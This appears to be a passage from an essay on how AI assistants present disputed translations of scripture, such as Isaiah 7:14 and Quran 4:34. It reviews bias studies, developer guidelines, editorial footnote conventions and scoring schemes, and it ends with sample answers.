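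The best defence of the corpus account is probably that the Coalition mainly measured how assistants framed their answers. Gemini and DeepSeek could have learned much the same account of Christian beliefs about Jesus, even though only Gemini presented Muslim and Jewish accounts alongside it. Post-training could easily change this framing without changing how a model translates a noun. The differences between platforms are therefore good evidence that training text alone doesn't determine an assistant's answers, but weak evidence about where the assistant gets its translation of *almah*.

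These replies make the hypothesis very hard to refute as long as the corpora stay private, because a defender can attribute any difference between two assistants to text that nobody else can examine.

### Post-training, instructions and retrieval

The products in these studies all differ in both training text and post-training, so none of the studies can separate the effects of the two. Some studies rule out other explanations better than others.

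| Study | Instructions from an app | Retrieval | Wording of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurlberg and colleagues | Likely to differ between apps | Possible | The same for every product |
| The Gospel Coalition | Possible | Used by some platforms | The same for every platform |
| Abdelaal and colleagues | No system prompt | In one Arabic model | The same for every model |
| Israelsen and colleagues | No system prompt | None | Varied, with little effect on the overall pattern |

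Models gave different advice about conversion even without a system prompt or web access. An app's instructions and retrieval may add to the differences between products, but they can't be the only cause.

The Gospel Coalition argues that post-training in particular shaped the answers, because several platforms began most of their answers to a question with the same sentence, which it calls mathematically improbable without human interference. But a model can repeat a sentence that nobody wrote for it. If each word of a 20-word opening has a 98% chance of following the words before it, the whole sentence will appear in about two answers out of three. Post-training often makes a model's answers less varied, so the Coalition may be right that the repetition arose at that stage. The repetition doesn't show that the company wanted that sentence or had any policy on the question.

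The Coalition also suggests that DeepSeek did well because its developers intervened less on religious questions. It lists the model as "DeepSeek R1 (0528 Qwen3 8B)", a small model that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen3 on the output of the larger R1. This involved a good deal of post-training, even if none of it concerned religion. The Coalition suspects Chinese censorship where DeepSeek did badly, on whether God exists and whether the Bible is reliable. It therefore attributes the low scores to deliberate intervention and the high ones to a lack of it, without having measured intervention in either case.

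The instructions and sources that app makers choose are a likely cause of the evangelical lean in Bible apps. Rees Green reports that BibleGPT learned from non-denominational evangelical Bible studies, and the researchers thought such choices had a huge influence. Stevens, a pastor who responded to the study in Premier Christianity, instead blames a bias towards American culture in the models themselves. Both could be right, since an American evangelical company might build an app on a model that already leaned its way. ChatGPT's answers are more useful than the Bible apps' for separating the two explanations, because OpenAI has no obvious reason to favour evangelical theology. If ChatGPT leaned as strongly as the Bible apps, that would suggest the model is the cause, while a much weaker lean would suggest the app makers' choices are.

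Some developers openly build assistants for one religious tradition. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, interviewed Raza Merchant, who founded the Shia chatbot hyder.ai because he thought general assistants lacked the context to answer Shia Muslims accurately. Merchant says the chatbot is meant to make clear where scholars disagree. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown also interviewed, points out that a group that trains a model to represent its religion still influences how users understand it. Other chatbots, such as AI Jesus and Text with Jesus, speak in the first person as God. Anné Verhoef, a philosopher whose work appears in North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel*, tested five Jesus chatbots. An app that has to speak as Jesus can hardly tell users that scholars disagree about what he meant, regardless of what its underlying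 model has learned.

Retrieval can also change an answer a great deal. Fanar-Sadiq, an Arabic assistant that looks up Islamic sources, scored 82% on Abdelaal and colleagues' full test, while the related model Fanar scored 66%. The researchers think the retrieval system probably helped. In the Coalition's benchmark, Grok most often cited X, Reddit and Wikipedia. Perplexity drew on models from more than one company and on web searches, so no single training corpus can explain its high score. *Navigating AI for Biblical Engagement* (Schwarting, 2025) treats retrieval-based tools as a category of Bible software, so the makers' choice of documents probably affects many readers.

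### The wording of the question

ChatGPT comes across very differently in the two Christian studies. The Coalition's graders saw it answer "Who is Jesus?" with separate Christian, Islamic and historical perspectives. But Kurlberg and colleagues were "struck" by the piety of its answers. One answer began "Ah, the Bible!", and another offered to walk with the user through a conversation about faith and identity.

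OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies, but the questions also invited different answers. Anyone, including a Muslim or an atheist, might ask who Jesus is. A person who asks what Exodus means "in my context" has suggested that the Bible is relevant to them. An assistant that tries to match its user would reasonably answer the second question more devotionally.

Users can remove most of the differences between platforms by asking for answers from a particular standpoint. The Coalition observes that every platform could score 100 if the prompt asked for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed. It left such requests out to see the platforms' default answers. If the observation is right, even Llama had learned the orthodox answers, so the training data can include readings that an assistant doesn't give by default.

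Follow-up questions can reveal a default reading that does not appear in an assistant's first answer. *Hermeneutic Priorities and Process in AI and LLMs* (2025) tested Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and Copilot, starting each topic with a baseline question. In an exchange that SharperIron reproduces, ChatGPT was asked whether Jesus now sits on David's throne in heaven, a question about prophecy that divides Christians. At first it stayed neutral, answering that Christians differ according to their approach to interpretation. The next prompt asked which view best fitted the priorities it had described, which pushed it towards choosing one. Whether a test records an assistant as balanced or partisan may therefore depend on which of these questions it asks.

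The kind of task also matters. In *Uncovering Theological and Ethical Biases in LLMs*, Elrod gave five earlier models creative writing tasks based on the Ten Commandments and the Book of Jonah, and found a prevalent progressive bias. This looks like the opposite of the evangelical lean in the Bible apps. Both the models and the tasks differed. A model asked to write something new from the Commandments may draw on modern ethical writing, while one asked to explain a verse may draw on Bible-study guides. People with different theological positions may also disagree about what counts as progressive.

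An assistant's answer depends partly on whether the question mentions religion. Axios reported that in a companion to the conversion study, models mentioned religion in 16% of their answers about grief and loss, far less often than the people surveyed thought it relevant. The same company's assistant could therefore give a devout answer about Exodus, a neutral one about Jesus, and one about a funeral that doesn't mention God. It is risky to call an assistant "evangelical" or "secular" based on one set of questions, because it may have a different default for each kind of question.

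Several factors seem to shape how an assistant answers general religious questions. The training text supplies the available readings and perhaps a common tendency, post-training strongly affects whether the assistant surveys several views, and the question strongly influences which habit appears. In a specialised app, the maker's instructions and documents could outweigh all of these.

### No test of the named disputes

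Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the readings that several deployed assistants give of Isaiah 7:14 or Quran 4:34. This is the main gap in the evidence on such assistants. A comparison would not require access to a company's training data, and anyone with an account could run a small one in an afternoon.

Existing studies come close to showing how deployed assistants handle disputed passages, but each has a limitation. Kurlberg and colleagues included specific verses, but the known example, Exodus 3–4, is two chapters long, so an answer about it can't easily show the effect of a single rendering. Lindsley compared the translation choices of models trained on slanted data, but the public abstract contains no results. In *Testing AI as a Rational Theologian*, Trepczyński (2025) found that chatbots running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 interpreted Bible passages correctly when tested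 on Christian theological materials. This is encouraging about their general ability, but contested texts have no agreed answer against which to judge an interpretation correct.

The nearest example for Quran 4:34 is a single published answer from MufassirQAS, a retrieval-based assistant for questions about Islam, introduced in *Improving LLM Reliability with RAG in Religious Question-Answering* (2024). Asked whether women or men are superior, the assistant quoted 49:13 and then referred to 4:34, describing men as "the protectors and maintainers of women". It did not mention the part of the verse with *daraba*.

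The assistant combined two translations in one answer without naming either. The quotation from 49:13 matches Saheeh International, while "protectors and maintainers" is Yusuf Ali's phrase in 4:34. Saheeh International's version of that verse has men "in charge of women", which sounds much more like a claim about authority. The user saw only the gentler wording. The source listed with the answer has a Turkish title, so the English phrases may well have come from the model's memory and not from the documents it looked up. One answer can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an assistant can look up documents and still not tell users whose translation they are reading.

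The general studies can't show what assistants say about disputed passages, because an assistant's theological lean doesn't determine its renderings. Evangelicals produced both the NIV and the ESV, yet in Romans 16:7 Junia is "among the apostles" in the NIV and well known "to the apostles" in the ESV. An app could sound evangelical and still give either answer about whether Paul knew a female apostle.

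## How a minority reading should be presented

Kurlberg and colleagues criticized chatbots for omitting alternative readings, and The Gospel Coalition criticized Gemini for including other perspectives. A developer can't learn from either criticism what an assistant should write when someone asks about Isaiah 7:14. Instructing the assistant to mention the minority view doesn't help much either, because which view is in the minority depends on whom one counts. In that verse, "young woman" is the minority rendering among English Bibles but the majority view among Hebrew specialists. "A god" in John 1:1 and "go away from them" in Quran 4:34 are minority renderings on almost any count.

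### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The announcement of its 29 October 2026 revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents the change as a way to give models good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Interpreting a disputed noun in a verse is a fair example of such a situation.

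Objectivity remains a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that most of the rules are defaults like this one, with firm limits only where people need protection.

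Suppose a user mentioned weeks ago that she sings in a Baptist choir, and now asks what Isaiah 7:14 means. If she had asked for a Baptist explanation, the model could give one. Since she hasn't, she should probably get the same account as anyone else under the rule against inferring a perspective. But the revised Spec also has a new subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people intend. One way to follow both rules would be to treat the choir as a clue to which Bible she owns, but not to which reading she wants. This only partly works, because her Bible's translators have already chosen between "virgin" and "young woman", so the model would still have to mention the other translation.

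In an earlier edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asked models to describe significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI has replaced that edition several times since. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the latest changes and found the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old, so OpenAI probably still takes this approach, though the quoted sentence may be gone.

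That sentence implies that the most widely accepted reading is also the one best supported by evidence. This is now true of the name Junia in Romans 16:7. For Isaiah 7:14 the two differ, so a model that followed the rule faithfully could justify giving most of its answer to either rendering.

The 2025 edition also separated questions of fact from moral questions. On questions of fact, models were to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, they were generally to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though they should say plainly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. Quran 4:34 raises both kinds of question. The meaning of *daraba* is a question of fact, and a model could say that "hit" has the stronger case. Whether a husband may hit his wife is a moral question, and the model would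 have to decide whether to treat it like slavery or like euthanasia, which OpenAI gave as an example of a question to leave open.

OpenAI's honesty rule looks stricter than its rule on balance. It counted "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as lying by omission. Learning that most Hebraists reject "virgin" would surely change many people's understanding of Isaiah. But a model that writes "virgin" because the word is common in its training data hasn't obviously withheld anything on purpose, so the rule may not cover this habit.

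Users also build readings into their questions, as in "Why did Isaiah predict a virgin birth?", which assumes one translation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update to the Spec that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The premise here depends on the translation rather than being strictly false. A good answer would point that out and still answer the question.

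The 2025 edition gave app developers more freedom. They could instruct the model to argue one side, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know about the instruction. A Bible app could therefore give only the reading "virgin". OpenAI set a higher standard for ChatGPT itself, where outside customisation must not introduce omissions that would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

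Anthropic relies more on judgement. It writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that in most cases it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rules Anthropic might have written. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Judgement is attractive for questions about Quran 4:34 because a student writing an essay and a woman afraid of her husband need very different replies, and nobody can write a rule for every case between them. But outsiders can't work out in advance what Claude should say to either, so it is hard to show that a particular answer fell short.

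Models also don't always follow written rules. OpenAI tested its models against the Spec and reported compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole Spec, so compliance on disputed verses could be much higher or much lower. OpenAI said in October that its models still didn't fully reflect the Spec.

### How editors mark a dispute

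Bible editors have long had to print one rendering while acknowledging another. The KJV's translators put alternatives in the margin in 1611, and modern versions use footnotes. In Isaiah 7:14 the NIV has "virgin" with the note "Or young woman", which presents both as possible translations of the Hebrew. The NRSV has "young woman" with the note "Gk the virgin", which gives the wording of the Greek version but doesn't present "virgin" as a possible translation of the Hebrew.

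A study Bible adds longer notes in which editors explain the passage. These notes belong to the edition, not the translation, so two study Bibles can print the same NIV text and explain Immanuel quite differently. Because the notes are separate from the verse, readers can tell the translation from the editors' interpretation. This was harder for readers of the Hilali-Khan Quran because its commentary was inside the verse.

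The Jewish Publication Society's 1985 translation of the Hebrew Bible uses two helpful labels in its notes. The translators wrote "Meaning of Heb. uncertain", which appears often in Job, where they were close to guessing. Where they had chosen a reading but knew readers would expect a different one, they began the note with "Others". In Psalm 23, for example, they chose "a valley of deepest darkness" and gave "the valley of the shadow of death" in an "Others" note.

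An assistant could easily label *almah* "The meaning of the Hebrew is uncertain" because that sounds modest. This would mislead readers, since most specialists think they know roughly what the noun means. "Others have 'virgin'" is closer to the truth. Calling the meaning uncertain suits *arsenokoitai* better, because no earlier use of the word survives.

Footnotes don't indicate how much support an alternative has. Wikipedia's editors have a rule for this called *due weight*. An article should cover the significant viewpoints in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence there. A view's popularity among the public or the editors doesn't count. A view that only a tiny minority holds may get no space in a general article, though it can have an article of its own. Under this rule, the reading "a god" might get a paragraph in an article on John 1:1 and several pages in one on the New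 World Translation.

The due-weight rule specifies whose acceptance matters, which OpenAI's 2025 wording left open. But it is hard to apply in a short reply. In a 5,000-word article, a view with a tenth of the support can have 500 words, enough for its best argument and the standard answer to it. In a 100-word reply, it has only ten words, enough to state the view but not to give a reason for it. A chat assistant therefore has to show how well supported a view is by describing its supporters rather than by the length of its coverage.

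### Four policies and what is wrong with them

An assistant could lead with the reading most specialists hold, since people who ask what a Hebrew noun means want the correct meaning, and those who have studied Hebrew are more likely to know it. But specialists in a language have no particular authority over which text a community should treat as scripture, as Augustine's preference for the Septuagint illustrates. Specialists also change their minds, as they have since 1970, when most of them thought Junia was a man.

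A model could instead *answer from within the user's tradition*. The Gospel Coalition has proposed something close to this, in which answers about a tradition are based on the consensus of its own adherents. The proposal has merit for questions about belief. Someone who asks what Catholics teach about Mary should hear the Catholic teaching, not a Baptist's or an atheist's summary of it.

*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) includes a similar idea in a benchmark for AI guidance on Christian questions. The benchmark penalises "tradition-flattening", such as giving Baptist counsel on a Catholic question or presenting different views of the Eucharist as a vague consensus. One of Chao's examples is a person whose Baptist grandmother and Catholic boyfriend disagree about whether his infant baptism was real. That person needs an accurate account of both positions, and an answer that sides with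 one would be less useful.

A consensus of adherents is hard to use in the disputes described here, because members of the same tradition often disagree. Evangelical Bibles differ on whether Junia was an apostle, and American Catholic bishops changed their minds about "young woman". Laleh Bakhtiar was a Muslim, but a rule that defined Islam's position by the consensus of Muslims would exclude her reading of 4:34 from every answer about the verse. Such a rule would also have to specify which adherents count. Catholic doctrine doesn't depend on a poll of Catholics, and a model loses points on Chao's benchmark for presenting defined Catholic dogma as private opinion.

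The policy also requires the assistant to know the user's tradition. If it guesses, it goes against OpenAI's rule about inferred preferences. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, warns that tailoring answers to a user's inferred beliefs may create echo chambers and works against a teaching tradition that values engagement with disagreement. A Jew and a Christian who ask what *almah* means are also asking about the same noun, so it would be odd to give them different answers.

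The evidence on what users want is incomplete. In the survey that accompanied the study of conversion advice, people considered religion relevant to grief far more often than the models mentioned it. This suggests that many users would welcome religious content they hadn't asked for, but it doesn't show that they want to hear only their own side of a disagreement about Hebrew.

A third policy is to *list all the serious readings*, and Ahmad gives the best argument for it. Islamic jurists call legitimate disagreement *ikhtilaf* and traditionally regard it as a normal and often productive result of careful interpretation. A chatbot that produces one fluent answer can make such a disagreement look like a consensus. Jurists also distinguish definitive evidence from presumptive evidence, but a chatbot's user may see an invented report, a weak one and an established minority position presented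 with equal confidence. Ahmad argues from how the systems work and hasn't measured how often this happens, but the evidence on unmarked defaults in Bible apps fits his account.

The best-known problem with lists is *false balance*, where two views get equal treatment despite very unequal support. "Some translators have 'the Word was God' and others have 'the Word was a god'" is true, but most readers would conclude that translators are fairly evenly split. The opposite mistake is to call the second rendering a mistranslation and say nothing more, even though Caragounis and Van der Watt allow that it is grammatically possible.

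Presenting a minority reading also makes the answer longer. Most questions about scripture don't depend on a disputed word, and a person who wants help with a reading at a wedding shouldn't have to get through a survey of scholarship. If every verse came with alternatives, people would learn to skip them, including the few that matter. Developers are already trimming responses. OpenAI's release notes describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats, and one in May that made overly long responses from GPT-5.5 Instant less common. The March update also reduced "overly declarative phrasing", which favors acknowledging other readings, but a note about a disputed rendering probably has to be short to be included at all.

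The simplest policy is to *give the common reading and name its translation*. "In the NIV, Isaiah 7:14 has 'the virgin'" is a few words longer than the bare verse, is true whatever one believes about the Hebrew, and shows the user where to check. This is enough for a verse that nobody disputes. But as the man's will illustrated, a translator's name gives the reader no reason to suspect a second reading. The policy also favours whichever translation is most widespread.

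These policies suit different parts of an answer, so they conflict less than they seem to. The translation should be named where the verse is quoted. Specialist opinion is the best guide to what a word can mean. If the user asks what a community believes, the best guide is that community's tradition. An answer should give a second reading a sentence if a doctrine or a rule of conduct depends on it and people who know the evidence still defend it in specialist publications. "A god" narrowly qualifies when someone asks about John 1:1 and the Trinity, but it needn't come up when someone wants the verse for a Christmas card.

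### Who counts as a specialist

All of this relies on phrases such as "most specialists", and the result can depend heavily on who is counted. As an invented example, suppose 100 scholars have published on a disputed Hebrew noun, 60 of them in university departments and 40 at seminaries that require staff to affirm that the Bible has no errors. Of these, 54 university scholars and 12 seminary scholars favour rendering A, and the rest favour B.

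| What gets counted | Share for A |
|---|---|
| All 100 scholars | 66% |
| University scholars only | 90% |
| Seminary scholars only | 30% |
| Articles, if each defender of B writes two and each defender of A writes one | 49% |

Seminary scholars should arguably be left out, since some of them could lose their jobs by changing their minds. But they may know Hebrew as well as anyone, and the editors of Christianity Today rightly noted in 1968 that doubts about prophecy can also shape a translation. Counting articles is worse than either including or excluding these scholars. People who think a question is settled stop writing about it while dissenters continue, so the published debate that a model learns from can look far more evenly split than opinion in the field.

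The specialists on Quran 4:34 work in different fields. A linguist can explain what *daraba* means with a person as its object, a historian of tafsir knows how commentators interpreted the verse, and a jurist knows what limits the law placed on it. A model that writes "scholars agree" combines their different claims into one that none of them made.

An assistant can avoid much of this by naming the group it means. Claims about "most specialists in Hebrew", "classical commentators" or "most English translations" are much easier to check than claims about "most scholars".

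### Instructions, licensed text and scoring

Developers who want better answers can start with the instructions they give the model. Chao wrote 120 scenarios and tested 14 models on them under four conditions, which produced 8,792 scored responses. The model had no special instructions in the first condition, and in the other three it had a guided default, a set of user preferences, or a request to compare perspectives. Those three conditions were part of what Chao calls a "structured harness", with rules about grounding claims in sources, representing traditions and referring people to human help.

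The harness raised scores by 3.96 points on average, and every model improved. Consistency under rewording and pressure rose from 92.88 to 98.02, which matters because assistants have given quite different impressions depending on how a question was phrased. The largest reported gain, 10.8 points, was in recognising when someone needed a pastor, a doctor, a lawyer or the emergency services.

Asking models to compare perspectives helped with what Chao calls secondary doctrine, meaning serious disagreements between churches over matters such as baptism and ordination, but it could do harm with primary doctrine, such as the Trinity, and in urgent pastoral situations. An instruction to "always give several views" is therefore a poor remedy, at least by this benchmark's standards.

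Those standards are openly Protestant, and they affect what counts as harm. If an answer denies creedal orthodoxy on primary doctrine, its score is capped at a low level, however well written it is. An answer that defended "a god" in John 1:1 as a Jehovah's Witness would might be capped this way. Three language models judged the answers, and Chao says strong claims about model rankings would need comparison with qualified human reviewers. As in the Pali study, the judges might also share the defaults of the models they scored.

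Isaiah 7:14 would be hard to sort under this scheme because the creeds include the virgin birth but don't define *almah*, the Hebrew noun often translated as "virgin" in that verse. A cautious model might treat the whole question as primary doctrine and defend "virgin" to be safe, although Christians who affirm every word of the Nicene Creed disagree about what *almah* means.

Ahmad recommends that Islamic chatbots name the translation they use, keep track of versions, and indicate which textual tradition lies behind an answer. But a model that quotes from memory can name the wrong translation, as several did in Kaiser's test, and a false label is arguably worse than none because it encourages trust.

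Retrieving the verse from a copy licensed by the publisher makes the quotation exact, but it doesn't change the choice of "virgin", and the accuracy may make the answer look more settled than before. Licensing the footnotes as well would help. The model would then receive "Or young woman" along with the verse, and the developer would only have to tell it not to drop the note.

A hand-made list of contested verses would be more practical than software that fetches two translations and compares them. English Bibles differ in almost every verse and hardly any of the differences matter, so the software would raise many false alarms. The Bible has about 31,000 verses, and a list of a few hundred might cover most of those where a doctrine depends on one word. Somebody would have to decide which verses to include, but others could read the list and object, which they can't do with a tendency hidden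 inside a model.

The choice of documents a chatbot searches matters as much as the search itself. Ahmad's survey of Islamic chatbots includes Ansari Chat, which retrieves from the Quran and hadith and offers multiple scholarly views; a UAE Fatwa Council service with a fixed authoritative corpus; several apps that disclose nothing about their sources; and some that answer from the Quran alone. An app that really kept to the Quran could quote "hit them" from 4:34 but would have no source for the jurists' limits.

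Finally, developers can score or train a model on how many defensible answers it covers. Researchers call this aim *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. The simplest score is the fraction of defensible readings that a response includes. A model that gives two of the three main readings of Romans 5:12 would score 2/3.

Turning that into a training target requires a penalty for length, and the result depends heavily on the size of that penalty. Suppose a passage has three readings with 80%, 15% and 5% of specialist support, each extra word deducts 0.002 points, and explaining a reading takes 40 words. Each reading included then adds a penalty of 0.08 points.

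| Reading's support | Gain if all readings count equally | Gain if readings count by support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 15% | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The model learns to include every reading if they all count equally, but to leave out the one with 5% support if they are weighted by support. Doubling the penalty per word would remove the 15% reading too. An engineer who adjusts these numbers is deciding whether to leave out a minority reading, as an editor does when cutting a footnote, but probably doesn't think of it that way.

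An answer that gives the three readings equal space and never mentions their support also gets full marks for coverage, despite its false balance. A better score would separately measure whether a reader could tell from the answer which reading has the most support, and among whom.

### An answer on Isaiah 7:14

Suppose a user asks what Isaiah 7:14 means and gives no other information. A reasonable reply might be:

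> Isaiah tells King Ahaz that a woman will have a son called Immanuel, and that the lands of Judah's enemies will lie in ruins before the boy can tell right from wrong. The NIV calls her "the virgin", and Matthew's Gospel applies the verse to the birth of Jesus. The NRSV has "the young woman", which most specialists in Hebrew consider the better translation of *almah*. The best evidence for "virgin" is that Jewish translators working before Christianity chose a Greek word that usually means "virgin". The choice affects whether Isaiah himself predicted a virgin birth, but Matthew and Luke both affirm the virgin birth directly.

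The answer begins with "a woman" because the passage's meaning doesn't depend on the disputed noun, and most people who ask want to know the meaning. It then gives each translation with the name of a Bible that uses it. Without those names, a reader might think that the assistant invented "the young woman" or that only unbelievers use it.

"Consider the better translation" is deliberately weaker than "have shown to be the meaning", and it is a claim only about translation. It would be wrong to write "most specialists say she was not a virgin", because the broader noun, "young woman", doesn't exclude virginity, and not all of these specialists deny that Immanuel's mother was a virgin.

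The answer gives the strongest argument for "virgin", the Greek translation, rather than the more popular claim that a sign has to be a miracle. The word "usually" is there because of Dinah in Genesis 34. Explaining that would take two more sentences and attach a rebuttal to the minority argument when the majority view has none. A user who wants to test the argument can ask.

The last sentence is the easiest to criticise. A Jewish user may find it irrelevant, and a sceptic may find it protective of Christian belief. It is worth including because many Christians who see "young woman" for the first time take it as an attack on the virgin birth, as McIntire did in 1952. If the user had asked only about the Hebrew, the assistant could leave it out.

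Even at over 100 words, the reply also leaves out whether the woman was already pregnant, who the boy was, and what Augustine thought of the Septuagint.

### An answer on Quran 4:34

Suppose now that someone asks what Quran 4:34 tells husbands to do, again with nothing to suggest why.

> The verse tells a husband who fears *nushuz* (roughly, serious misconduct) from his wife to advise her, then to stay away from her bed. The third step is "hit them" in Muhammad Abdel Haleem's translation, and classical commentators and most translators understand the Arabic that way. Jurists restricted it heavily, forbidding blows to the face or any that leave a mark. Some translators add "lightly" or "gently", based on such restrictions rather than the verse itself. Laleh Bakhtiar's translation has "go away from them", but few translators follow her, because the verb normally means "hit" when its object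 is a person. Other Muslim reformers accept "hit" but question whether the permission still applies.

| Wording | What it replaces | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "*nushuz*, roughly serious misconduct" | "disobedience" | Translators disagree about this word too, and "roughly" admits it without starting a second discussion |
| "hit them" in Abdel Haleem's translation | "the Quran says to hit them" | The English belongs to a translator |
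| "classical commentators and most translators" | "scholars" | It names groups whose views a reader can look up |
| "take those words from such restrictions" | "soften the verse" | "Soften" would accuse the translators of a motive |
| "few translators follow her, because" | "some translate it differently" | It gives the standing of the reading and the reason for it |
| "question whether the permission still applies" | "reject the verse" | They accept the verse and dispute its present force |

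Bakhtiar's rendering gets one sentence in the reply, and half of that sentence is the objection to it. Her supporters could fairly complain that the reply leaves out her argument from the Prophet's own conduct. But including that argument would mean including the response to it, and the paragraph would then be mostly about a reading that few translators accept. If the user had asked whether any Muslims translate the verse differently, the reply should have put her argument first and explained it properly.

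Leaving Bakhtiar out entirely would be worse than omitting the minority view in most disputes with such uneven support. A reader who has never heard of her may find "go away from them" on a website and conclude that either the website or everyone else has been lying. One sentence about her reading is enough to prevent that. The reply should also mention the reformers who accept "hit", because without them it would suggest that a Muslim who opposes domestic violence has to accept her grammatical argument.

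The reply takes no position on whether hitting is wrong because the user asked what the verse says. If a husband asks whether he may hit his wife, an assistant should tell him no before it says anything about the Arabic. If a woman writes that her husband quotes this verse and that she is afraid of him, the assistant should explain how to get help before it discusses the translation. Chao describes a very similar Christian scenario, in which a spouse cites church teaching on submission to someone who feels unsafe at home, and treats it as a pastoral emergency that calls for safety guidance.
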